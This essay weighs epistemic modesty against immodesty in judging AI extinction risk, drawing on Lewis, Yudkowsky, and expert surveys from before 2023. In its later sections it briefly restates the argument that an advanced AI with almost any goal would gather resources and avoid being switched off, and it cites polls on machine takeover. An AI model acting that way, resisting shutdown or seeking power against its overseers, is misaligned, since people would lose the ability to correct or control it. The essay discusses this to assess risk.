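# Epistemic modesty, immodesty and belief in AI extinction risk, before and after 2023

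## What epistemic modesty and immodesty mean, and the AI claims they were applied to

Epistemic modesty is the policy of basing the strength of one's beliefs more on the views of peers and experts than on one's own reading of the arguments. Epistemic immodesty is the willingness to trust one's own reading over expert opinion when one sees reason to think the experts are wrong. Philosophers call this choice the problem of peer disagreement. "Conciliationists" hold that a person who disagrees with an equally able judge should move toward that judge's view, while defenders of "steadfastness" hold that the person may keep their own.

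The choice between modesty and immodesty matters a lot for AI extinction risk, the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. Nobody can test for this outcome in advance, and few people can assess the technical arguments themselves, so most opinions rely on someone else's. For years modesty was a common reason for setting the worry aside, since most of the people who built AI systems did not seem to share it. Then some of the most prominent of them began to voice it, and modesty started to become a reason to take it seriously.

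### Lewis's case for modesty

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) sets out a strong and unusually explicit version of the policy. Lewis, who then worked on catastrophic biological risks, was writing for effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways of doing good, and rationalists, a largely online movement devoted to better reasoning. These overlapping communities took AI risk seriously early, and he thought both trusted their own judgment too much.

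He argues that the credences (degrees of belief stated as probabilities) of one's epistemic peers and superiors should dominate one's own in nearly every case. An epistemic peer is someone as likely as oneself to be right about the question. One's own conviction still counts, but no more than any other peer's, so in a group of a hundred peers it gets a hundredth of the weight.

Hardly anyone disputes a weak form of epistemic modesty. If all the neighbours have put their bins out on Tuesday, a person who remembered collection day as Thursday should at least wonder whether they are wrong. Lewis defends a much stronger form, both as a truth about ideal reasoners and as advice to follow in practice.

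Lewis's main example has two peers, Adam and Beatrice, looking at a tree. They have argued at length and each knows everything the other knows, yet Adam gives a credence of 0.8 that the tree is an oak and Beatrice gives 0.4. An outsider, Oliver, knows nothing about trees but knows that the two are equally reliable. He has no reason to favour either, so he should take the midpoint, 0.6. If the pair disagreed about ten thousand more trees, Oliver would make smaller errors by splitting the difference each time than by leaning toward one of them. Lewis points out that Adam and Beatrice also know they are equally reliable. Adam should therefore think he is as likely as Beatrice to be missing something and move to 0.6, and so should Beatrice.

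Lewis argues that Adam's 0.8 already takes into account everything he noticed, including the leaves, so accepting 0.6 doesn't require him to ignore what he saw, though it may seem to. If Adam accepts 0.6 and then moves back up to 0.7 because the leaves look like oak leaves, he counts them twice, once in the 0.8 and again in the adjustment. The result is the same as giving his own opinion three quarters of the weight and Beatrice's one quarter.

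Giving extra weight to one of two equally reliable judgements makes the combined estimate less accurate. In a simple model, each person's judgement is a noisy measurement of the right answer, with independent errors of the same variance, σ². Weighting two judgements equally gives the combined estimate a variance of σ²/2. Weights of three quarters and one quarter give (9/16 + 1/16)σ², or 5σ²/8, which is a quarter higher. Averaging more people's judgements helps further, because the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of people. It is about a third of one person's error with ten people and a tenth with a hundred. These results depend on the errors being independent. Lewis himself discounts the worldwide majority for belief in God because believers did not each arrive at it separately.

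He also admits that plain averaging is not quite the right formula, and gives a case where it fails badly. Someone flips two coins out of sight. One person learns that the first coin landed heads, the other learns that the second did, and each reports a probability of 1/2 that both are heads. The average is 1/2, but the correct answer is 1, because anyone who had seen tails would have reported 0. So when peers hold different evidence, the right joint credence can lie outside the range of their reports. Averaging is best justified in cases like the oak, where everyone has already shared all their evidence.

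A person should move more than halfway toward the view of someone better placed to judge. Lewis compares a layperson's brain to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock. The sundial adds practically nothing once you have the clock's reading. He therefore proposes, as a rule of thumb, that a person identify the plausible expert class for a question, meaning the group whose opinion deserves to be treated as authoritative, and believe any answer that class converges on. If the class does not converge, the person should have little confidence in any answer, however compelling one seems.

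He illustrates the second half with the minimum wage. An introductory economics course teaches what looks like a decisive argument that a minimum wage destroys jobs, yet a poll of 38 American economists found them fairly evenly divided on whether it would do so for low-skilled workers. Since they have all taken the introductory course, they probably know other relevant things, and a student who finds the argument unanswerable should hold its conclusion tentatively.

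If the student has thought of a new argument, Lewis recommends forecasting what the experts would believe after hearing it, allowing for people's usual fondness for their own ideas, and then publishing it to find out. If the experts are unmoved, the argument was probably weaker than it looked. Lewis calls the alternative explanation, that the experts are too biased to understand it, "suspiciously self-serving". A critic who shows that experts have a poor record also has to show a better one.

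One objection is that the policy undermines itself. Few philosophers who study disagreement accept anything as strong as Lewis's view, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and become less modest. Lewis has no full reply. He notes that many theories run into problems when applied to themselves, and settles for being modest about everything except the norms of modesty, which he concedes is inelegant. This exception is a real weakness, because he backs his own judgement against most of the relevant experts on at least one question, and a critic can fairly ask why he should do so only on that one.

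### Two credences for one person

If everybody deferred, nobody would examine the evidence, and the consensus would have no basis. Lewis deals with this by letting a person hold two credences. A credence by one's own lights is the probability supported by one's own reading of the arguments alone. An all-things-considered credence also counts other people's opinions as evidence. After the argument about the tree, Adam's credence is 0.8 by his own lights and 0.6 all things considered.

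Confusing the two numbers distorts the result when people pool their opinions. Suppose Beatrice, whose own reading was 0.4, has deferred and now announces 0.6, while Adam still announces 0.8. Charlie studies the tree and privately arrives at 0.4. The three independent readings of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 average about 0.53, but Charlie averages the announced 0.8 and 0.6 with his own 0.4 and gets 0.6. He has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times. With more people in the chain, a whole group can end up deferring to a consensus that few of its members reached for themselves. So Lewis advises people to publish the number by their own lights, which others can aggregate, and mostly keep the all-things-considered number for private use. Keeping the two separate also lets a researcher spend years arguing in earnest for a minority theory while accepting that it is probably wrong.

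Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award and later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has estimated the existential risk from AI both with and without adjusting for other people's opinions. In 2024 he said that he actually thought the risk was above 50 percent, but that 10 to 20 percent was plausible once he took into account the opinions of the people he knew. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives only the higher figure, as his personal estimate. That is accurate, and it is the right figure to pool with other people's estimates, but it is not what Hinton believes on balance.

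### Immodesty

Yudkowsky, an early and persistent writer on the dangers of AI, argued against modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He proposes asking whether each institution's incentives would lead it to the right answer, and trusting one's own analysis where they would not. But the book's closing chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* (Yudkowsky, 2017), calls both modesty and immodesty "bad heuristics", because people who correct for one error tend to overshoot into the other. He would rather people bet on everything they can check and learn from the results how far to trust themselves.

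Lewis grants that expert groups sometimes go wrong in predictable ways, but he doubts that this happens often or visibly enough for outsiders to identify these cases and do better than the experts. Much of the disagreement is therefore about facts, and the answer could differ between subjects.

### Four claims about AI

It could also differ within a subject. People who argue over "AI risk" often run together four claims that call for different evidence:

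- Very capable AI is coming, within some stated period.
- Such AI could cause human extinction.
- The probability that it will do so is of a given size, say 5 percent or 50 percent.
- Alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, will almost certainly fail.

Someone can expect AI to match human workers within ten years without thinking it threatens anyone's survival, or can accept that extinction is possible but put the chance at one in ten thousand. Even someone nearly certain that alignment will fail need not be nearly certain of extinction, because governments might stop companies from building the systems. Yudkowsky and Soares complain about single-number estimates of doom for this reason. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, they distinguish people who give a high number because they think the world mostly cannot prevent the catastrophe from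 people who give one because they think the world can prevent it but won't.

The Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence declaration from 2023, calls for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it commits a researcher to the view that extinction is a real possibility, but not to a date or percentage. The signatories' own estimates, reproduced in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, vary widely. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, put the chance of catastrophe at around 20 percent. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, put it above 80 percent, up from about 20 percent two years earlier. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in 2011 that it might be 5 percent or might be 50, and that he doubted anyone had a good estimate. Yudkowsky and Soares chose these quotations to show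 that alarm is widespread, so they can't be used to estimate the field's average. A person who defers to this group learns that the danger is real but very little about how large it is.

The estimates vary partly because people are estimating different things. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method for training chatbots on human feedback, gave a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46 percent chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future in some way within the same period. Either figure could be quoted as "Christiano's estimate", though the second is more than twice the first.

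The blogger Scott Alexander is the clearest case of someone who is modest about one of the four claims, when powerful AI will arrive, and much less modest about another, how dangerous it will be. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), he gives a 50 percent chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. He mostly takes his dates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and admits that he prefers the later dates within that group partly out of what he calls cowardice about outside opinion. But he puts the chance of doom at 20 percent, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, said in 2023 that it was 70 percent and that people below about 20 percent were being very unreasonable.

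Alexander's reason is close to the second half of Lewis's rule. The specialists who know alignment best are mostly more pessimistic than he is, while ordinary AI researchers, the public and common sense are more optimistic. He gives the two sides about equal weight, finds that they cancel, and is left with an opinion he describes as ignorant. Strict averaging would require slightly more, because it would put him midway between two equally weighted camps, wherever he started, and not just somewhere between them.

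Kokotajlo's remark shows immodesty about the size of the risk, since he treats much lower estimates as mistakes rather than as a reason to lower his own. Hinton is modest about the size of the risk when he lowers his estimate from above 50 percent to between 10 and 20 percent. People could also combine modesty and immodesty in other ways. A skeptic could accept on the signatories' authority that extinction is possible, yet trust their own conviction that present methods will never produce an AI capable of it. Someone else could defer to experts on everything except alignment, having read the proposed techniques and found them hopeless. That last position does not require complete certainty. Hinton had suggested that Yudkowsky is 99.999 percent confident of disaster, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny this and call that degree of confidence insane.

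The dividing line is 2023 because Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other researchers signed public warnings that year. People who deferred to AI experts had previously seen few of them warn of the risk, but to dismiss it now, they needed a reason to discount some of the most cited scientists in the field.

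## The modest case for dismissing AI extinction risk before 2023

In 2014 and early 2015, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates each warned that AI might one day threaten humanity. None of them did AI research, so anyone inclined to defer to experts would have wanted to hear from people who did. Several journalists asked some AI researchers, and most of those they quoted were unworried.

Their answers supported a simple argument. The people who build AI are best placed to judge whether it could destroy humanity, and they do not seem to fear it. Those who do fear it mostly work in other fields. When outsiders predict that a technology will end in catastrophe and its engineers disagree, the outsiders are usually wrong. Someone without special knowledge should therefore put the risk very low, even if they can't fault the reasoning in *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick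 Bostrom's book-length account of the danger.

This argument directly applies Lewis's rule that one should believe whatever the expert class converges on, and it is stronger than it may sound. A layperson convinced by Bostrom's book is in much the same position as the economics student who finds the case against the minimum wage unanswerable. AI researchers could read the same book, and they also knew how the systems worked.

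### What the builders said

Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) stated the argument about as plainly as anyone did. Its writer contrasted Gates with "genuine A.I. researchers" and asked why anyone should listen to him if the people who knew the field best gave superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, a low priority. He had interviewed Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, Yoshua Bengio, and the two founders of a startup called Vicarious. He said he had chosen them for their work on machine learning, not for their published opinions. A few months later, the technologist Ramez Naam made the same case in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), quoting four researchers. One of them, LeCun, said that most people who imagined an AI removing its own safeguards were not AI researchers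 or even computer scientists.

The most famous quotation came from Andrew Ng, the founder of the Google Brain project and then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots* he compared trying to keep AI from becoming evil to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Overpopulation there might one day kill people, but nobody can usefully work on it now. Ng also thought human-level AI was far off for a technical reason. Translation systems had processed more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human learning must work very differently and that researchers would need new ideas to match it. A layperson would struggle to check a judgement like that, so it is a good candidate for deference.

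Others thought the fear was confused as well as premature. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, said that people who feared superintelligence were confusing intelligence with autonomy, and that a smarter computer would not start choosing its own goals. Michael Littman of Brown University called the idea that machines would enslave or destroy humanity "purely science fiction". *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* (Polhemus, 2015) reports that Littman tested the idea of runaway intelligence against the growth rate of computing power and the known difficulty of the computational problems involved.

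Bengio, who later became one of the leading voices of concern, complained of "fear-mongering" in Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (March 2015) and worried that people who believed the claims of extreme danger might attack researchers. A person who deferred to the pioneers of deep learning that spring had good reason to feel reassured. The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), similarly reported that the people who said AI was not a problem tended to work in AI.

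Some people argued from earlier scares that outsiders who predict doom are usually wrong. In March 2017 the economist Scott Sumner wrote on Econlib that AI frightened him, and a reader named Gordon replied by bringing up the Year 2000 bug, the fear that software storing years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century. Gordon recalled that the alarm had come from people with a moderate knowledge of computers, while most of those who wrote date-handling code had stayed calm. He wanted to hear from people working in AI and wrote, "If they express concern, then I'll be concerned."

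The Year 2000 bug is an imperfect example, since companies and governments spent heavily on repairing their code beforehand and nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. The failure of every past prediction of human extinction is also weak evidence, because nobody would be around to record a success. Even so, I doubt many people would bet on the outsiders in a typical dispute of this kind, and a modest person only needs to know which side is usually right. The claim about what the builders believed is weaker, because half a dozen interviews cannot establish the opinion of a field with thousands of researchers.

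### Etzioni's poll

Etzioni tried to supply the missing number with a survey. *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent the anonymous survey on his behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, a title it gives for long and significant contributions to the field. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

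Eighty fellows, or 41 percent, replied. None chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 chose never. In September Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity". He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he counted the 92.5 percent who chose more than 25 years or never as agreeing with him.

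The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Someone can expect it in forty years and also expect it to kill everyone. Russell had himself answered the survey with "more than 25 years", and the article had in effect counted him as unworried. Bostrom would have been counted the same way, since he thought the dates in his own expert surveys were too early. Dafoe and Russell added that the same data would have supported the headline that 75 percent of experts considered superintelligence inevitable, and that nobody ignores climate change because its worst effects are decades away.

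I think this objection refutes the headline. In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and maintained that the article had offered unique data, but he did not defend the inference that superintelligence poses little danger because it will arrive late. The poll is good evidence for the narrower claim that few senior researchers in 2016 expected superintelligence within a generation.

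Dafoe and Russell made a weaker case when they offered a number of their own, from an earlier survey in which more than half of the responding top-cited researchers gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Only 29 people in that group had replied, so "more than half" could mean fifteen researchers, and an outcome can be bad on balance without anything close to extinction. They also recalled that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a great expert can be badly wrong about what his field will make possible, but, like the Year 2000 bug, it does not show how often experts are wrong.

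Etzioni was less dismissive than his headline. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the developments he later said he would take as warnings that human-level AI was approaching: fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, success at limited versions of the Turing test, and systems that formulate their own learning problems. He disagreed with Bostrom largely about urgency. So did Ng, who allowed that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years and told Fortune (2016) that he didn't object to committees studying the question as long as he did not have to sit on one.

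### What researchers answered when someone asked about danger

Bostrom and another philosopher, Vincent Müller, ran the earlier survey that Dafoe and Russell cited, and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016). They sent a questionnaire to 549 people in four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. Respondents had to suppose that machines would at some point carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average, they gave 18 percent to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

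A modest dismisser had good reason to distrust that average. Two thirds of the replies came from people at two conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, one on the philosophy of AI and one on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Those groups put the chance of existential catastrophe at 18 and 24 percent respectively. Members of the Greek AI association put it at 6 percent, though only a tenth of them answered, and the world's hundred most-cited AI researchers put it at 8 percent. So the people who best fit the description "those who build AI" were much less worried than those at the AGI conference, but even 8 percent is far too high to count as dismissing the risk.

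Larger surveys followed. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, describe what became the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). In 2016 they wrote to all 1,634 authors they could reach from two leading machine-learning conferences, without mentioning what the survey was about, and 352 replied. A team that included two of the same researchers repeated the question about outcomes with authors from the same two conferences in late 2019 and got 373 answers, which Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, report. The three sets of answers look like this:

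| Long-run outcome for humanity | Müller and Bostrom, most-cited researchers, 2013 (mean) | Grace and colleagues, 2016 (median) | Zhang and colleagues, 2019 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance good | 40% | 25% | 27% |
| More or less neutral | 19% | 20% | 16% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 8% | 5% | 2% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because a few high answers can raise a mean but not a median, and medians need not add to 100. But they all show that researchers thought a good outcome much more likely than a bad one, which fits the cheerful tone of the interviews, and still gave catastrophe some probability. The 2019 median of 2 percent is the figure that best supports dismissing the risk, but half of the respondents gave 2 percent or more to an outcome for which the survey's example was human extinction.

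ESPAI ran again in 2022, with 738 respondents from the same two conferences. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, by its leader Katja Grace, reports that the median probability given for extinction or something similar has been at least 5 percent in every wave. Grace agrees with the dismissers that if nobody who worked in AI were worried, the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured, but she thinks the surveys show that some people who work in AI are worried.

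Language researchers gave a similar answer to a differently worded question. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a May and June 2022 survey of people in natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. It analysed 327 replies from people with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, about 5 percent of everyone who qualified. Of those who took a side, 36 percent agreed it was "plausible" that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some of the others commented that they would have agreed to something milder than nuclear war. The sample leaned toward Americans and Twitter users, and someone who calls a catastrophe plausible may still think it improbable. But with about a third of respondents agreeing, the field had no consensus that the danger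 was imaginary.

There may never have been a modest case for dismissing AI extinction risk. Müller and Bostrom also describe a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists by the British AI pioneer Donald Michie. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

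### Silence and dissent

So researchers were less unanimous in the surveys than in the interviews. One reason is that journalists kept going back to the same few people. Scott Alexander complained of this in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a May 2015 post on Slate Star Codex that answered Naam and *Popular Science*. He had seen the standard reply to AI risk change from "only crackpots believe this" to "no real experts believe this", so he listed well-known researchers who had spoken of extreme risk or of AI soon surpassing humans. They included Russell, Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the leading textbook on reinforcement learning.

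A list like that refutes the claim that no experts were worried, but it can't show what share of experts were, any more than Naam's four quotations could. Some people on it were not alarmed. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, expected intelligent machines to replace humanity and welcomed it.

The participants' own impressions of the field were no better. Ng said that most of the people he talked to did not think AI was on a path to consciousness. Russell said that senior researchers who had never voiced concern in public were telling him privately that the problem needed serious attention. Both probably reported accurately what they had heard, but people choose whom they talk to and what they tell them. Michael and colleagues draw on the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, who suggested that a field's received wisdom may depend less on what most people in it think than on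 what they believe most others think. The language researchers had to guess one another's answers, and some of their guesses were badly wrong. They expected 47 percent of their colleagues to believe that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 percent did. They correctly guessed that opinion was split on the importance of AGI. Nobody ran the same test in 2015, so we don't know whether researchers then were wrong about their colleagues or only outsiders were.

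Another reason for the gap is that observers mistook experts' lack of worry, or of work on the problem, for a judgement that the risk was low. *Popular Science*, for example, treated it as significant that Vicarious was doing nothing about superintelligence. But an expert's silence is testimony that the risk is small only if they have examined the danger and rejected it. They may also be quiet because they have never thought about it, or because they accept it and consider it someone else's job for now.

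The dismissers' conclusion depended heavily on reading AI researchers' calm as considered rejection of the arguments for danger, as an example with invented probabilities shows. Suppose someone starts with a 10 percent credence that advanced AI is seriously dangerous, and that researchers would seem calm with probability 0.9 if it were safe and 0.6 if it were dangerous, since most of them are busy with other things. By Bayes' rule, their calm multiplies the odds of danger by 0.6/0.9, which lowers the 10 percent only to about 7. Now suppose instead that the researchers have studied the arguments carefully and would reject them with probability 0.9 if AI were safe but only 0.1 if it were dangerous. Their rejection lowers the same 10 percent to about 1. When a commenter told Sumner that people in AI weren't worried, he replied that he would expect that even if there were hidden dangers.

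Grace and colleagues collected the best evidence on whether researchers were calm because they dismissed the problem or because they thought it could wait. They showed respondents an excerpt from Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might pose a risk, and asked whether it pointed to an important problem. Eleven percent said it was not a real problem, 19 percent said it was not an important one, and the other 70 percent called it at least moderately important. Yet 63 percent rated working on it now as less valuable than working on other problems in the field. If the same people answered both questions, at least 33 percent must have thought that the problem mattered but could wait, and an outside observer would have been unable to tell them from people who dismissed it.

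The 30 percent who rejected Russell's argument are genuine dissenters, as are Littman and Etzioni, and a modest person should count them. Others had barely considered the subject. A third of the respondents said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about when machines would outperform humans at everything, and they had probably not thought much harder about what would happen next. Their lack of alarm is weak evidence of safety. But reflection might not have alarmed them. In the 2023 wave of ESPAI, the people who had thought least about the social effects of such machines gave the same median risk as everyone else.

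Some people took the leading skeptics' words as grounds for dismissing the risk, but the skeptics themselves did not always agree. The Week's *Bill Gates* counters Gates with a remark by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft that he fundamentally did not think humans would lose control of AI. Horvitz had also said that the stakes justified investing time and effort even if the chance was small. LeCun thought an AI uprising very unlikely and very distant, but still wanted precautionary measures and ethics panels. Alexander quoted both men and argued that skeptics and believers mostly agreed that a few bright people should start work on the problem, and that nobody should panic or ban research. He played down a real disagreement about how soon the work was needed, but he was right that a low estimate of the risk is not a reason to ignore it.

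Someone who practised modesty carefully in 2016 would therefore have thought powerful AI was decades away and a good outcome likelier than a bad one. They would have put the probability of extinction or something like it at a few percent, since no expert consensus supported a figure near zero. They would probably also have favoured more safety research, since 48 percent of the respondents to Grace and colleagues wanted society to give it higher priority and only 12 percent wanted lower. The evidence was thinner in early 2015, when most of the dismissive articles appeared. Müller and Bostrom's survey was public, but a reader could fairly have doubted 29 replies to a questionnaire that mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book. Those doubts were a reason to be unsure what AI researchers believed, but the articles dismissed the risk as if the question were settled.

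## The immodest case for believing in AI extinction risk before most experts did

By 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued for more than a decade that advanced AI would be disastrous unless someone first worked out how to align it. He held no academic post and worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small, donation-funded nonprofit he had co-founded. An epistemically modest person would have lowered their estimate of the risk to a few percent, like the researchers in the surveys. Yudkowsky thought that would be a mistake, and much of *Inadequate Equilibria* explains when a person may trust their own analysis over a profession's.

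### When an outsider can know better

He starts with the stock market, where he is as modest as Lewis. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the book's opening chapter, he points out that thousands of well-paid analysts look for mispriced shares in large companies. Whoever finds one can make a fortune by trading on it, which corrects the price. An amateur who thinks such a share is badly mispriced has almost certainly missed something.

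A central bank works differently. Yudkowsky believed that the Bank of Japan was creating far too little money and costing the country trillions of dollars in growth. When a friend asked how a non-economist could claim to know this, he answered that only the Bank could change the policy, and its governors earned no more if the economy grew. Outsiders who spotted the mistake couldn't profit from it either, because share prices already reflected the bad policy. The mistake could therefore last for years.

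Soon afterwards the Bank changed course, and Yudkowsky reports that real output, which had been falling, then grew by 2.3 percent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, and Yudkowsky calls the example cherry-picked. One reader of the chapter replied that Japan's output per working-age adult had grown by 1.4 percent a year between 1992 and 2007, not far behind 2.0 percent in the United States, and that Japanese unemployment had never risen above 5.6 percent.

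He also relied on economists for the right policy rather than working it out himself. He followed a dispute among them and sided with a group that included Scott Sumner, and he later found that Nobel laureates had criticised the Bank too. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a later chapter, he says that picking the right side in a dispute between experts takes far less work than improving on what all of them know. He compares the two to guessing which of four runners will win a fifty-kilometre race and winning it oneself. He thinks a person can pick sides often but should expect to make an original advance perhaps twice in a lifetime at most, and that anyone who counts more than ten such advances of their own is a crackpot.

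The early case for AI risk was closer to the harder kind. Hardly any AI researchers were making it in public in the early 2000s, so Yudkowsky had no established side to join. He, Bostrom and a few others had to develop much of the argument themselves. By Yudkowsky's own standard, people should very rarely make claims of this sort.

He also warns that anyone who looks for dysfunction will find it, whether or not it is there. He once bet $25 that physicists would not discover the Higgs boson, partly because he had read attacks on string theory and doubted that theoretical physics was sound enough to predict a new kind of particle. He lost, and stopped making bets like that.

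### What a rule of self-doubt leaves out

Every crank believes the experts are wrong for reasons only the crank can see, so a modest person may want a rule against reasoning this way at all. In *Hero Licensing*, an imagined conversation between his younger self and a modest critic, Yudkowsky (2017) objects that such a rule doesn't distinguish good reasoning from bad. The critic reminds him that being wrong feels just like being right, which is true, but the critic could say the same to someone who was right.

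His book makes the same point with dreams. Dreamers often believe they are awake. If they always did, and people slept for a third of their lives, someone who considered only their belief that they were awake would have to put the chance they were dreaming at one in three. Nobody reasons like this, because waking life differs from dreams in ways a waking person can notice. That person is entitled to use the evidence, even though a dreamer would misuse the same argument.

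The rule can lead people to ignore useful evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that of every 100 people who think they have caught a profession in an error, 5 are right. Someone who knows only that they are in this group should put their chance of being right at 5 percent. Now suppose they have also bet on their judgements for years and mostly won, and that 60 percent of the correct contrarians have such a record but only 10 percent of the mistaken ones do. That is 3 of the 5 and 9.5 of the other 95, so the chance of being right is 3 in 12.5, or 24 percent. Ignoring the record would be an error, but the contrarian is still probably wrong. Yudkowsky and Lewis disagree largely about how often further evidence can raise that chance above 50 percent.

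Yudkowsky tests his own judgment by experiment where he can. When a standard light box did nothing for his wife's severe winter depression, he didn't assume that doctors would already have tried much brighter light. He spent about $600 on 130 bulbs and hung them around the house, and her symptoms mostly went away. If the bulbs hadn't helped, he would have lost only $600. He couldn't run a trial like this for AI extinction, the question he cared about most, so he had to rely on arguments and his reading of the field.

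### What AI researchers were rewarded for

Yudkowsky recalls in *Inadequacy and Modesty* that before 2015, plenty of effort went into making AI more capable and almost none into alignment. A modest observer might have concluded that alignment research was pointless, since academics would otherwise have been doing it. The same reasoning is sound for a banknote that has lain for hours on the floor of a busy station, because someone would have picked it up if it were real.

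The lack of research on AI extinction risk would be evidence against the risk only if researchers had something to gain by studying it. AI researchers earned salaries, publications and prestige by building systems that did something new. Hardly anyone rewarded them for forecasting what much more powerful systems would do to the world, and a researcher who tried risked looking foolish. We would therefore expect few of them to study the risk whether or not it was real.

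Yudkowsky used the same reasoning to defend MIRI. When people in Europe who worked on existential risk asked why he thought MIRI could do better than academia, he replied that its donors let it avoid the pressure to publish constantly, and that this pressure discourages long and risky projects. He says in *Living in an Inadequate World* that they kept taking this as a claim that MIRI's staff were better than academics. He had meant that suitable incentives sometimes let ordinary people do things that brilliant people with unsuitable incentives can't.

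This explains how a field could overlook a serious danger, and it makes researchers' silence weaker evidence of safety. But it isn't evidence that the danger exists, because researchers would have neglected an imaginary danger in the same way. The early believers argued for the danger directly. They said that a machine far more intelligent than people would be hard to stop, that almost any goal would give it reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, and that nobody knew how to give a machine goals that would remain safe once it was that capable. Someone who finds this argument weak has no reason to change their mind on learning that researchers had poor incentives to examine it.

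### Why experts might not raise the alarm

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* argues that researchers would not speak up in time, even as the danger came closer. It opens with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires while smoke seeped into the room. Five of eight groups of three never reacted or reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 percent of the time.

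Yudkowsky argues that each person tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, sees only calm faces, and stays put. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but it gets people moving because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He expected AI to produce plenty of smoke but nothing that worked like an alarm, because people could always dispute what any particular advance meant.

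He gives several reasons why the experts' own judgement would not fill the gap. Even inventors misjudge how close they are to succeeding, and people outside the leading project know even less. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one.

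Researchers who thought AGI was distant also tended to cite their own experience. They didn't know how to build it, their daily work was very hard, and their systems still seemed stupid. Yudkowsky replies that all of this would remain true until shortly before AGI arrived. He argues that companies pay their best engineers to do whatever is difficult at the time, so the work always feels difficult, even though about five years later better tools let a graduate student do the same thing in a week.

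Yudkowsky once tested experts' confidence at a conference. A panel of famous researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, and he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. Their answers were a robot that puts away clean dishes without breaking any, and a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can tell what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky concluded that people who struggled to say what AI could not do in two years had no real basis for saying what it could not do in ten.

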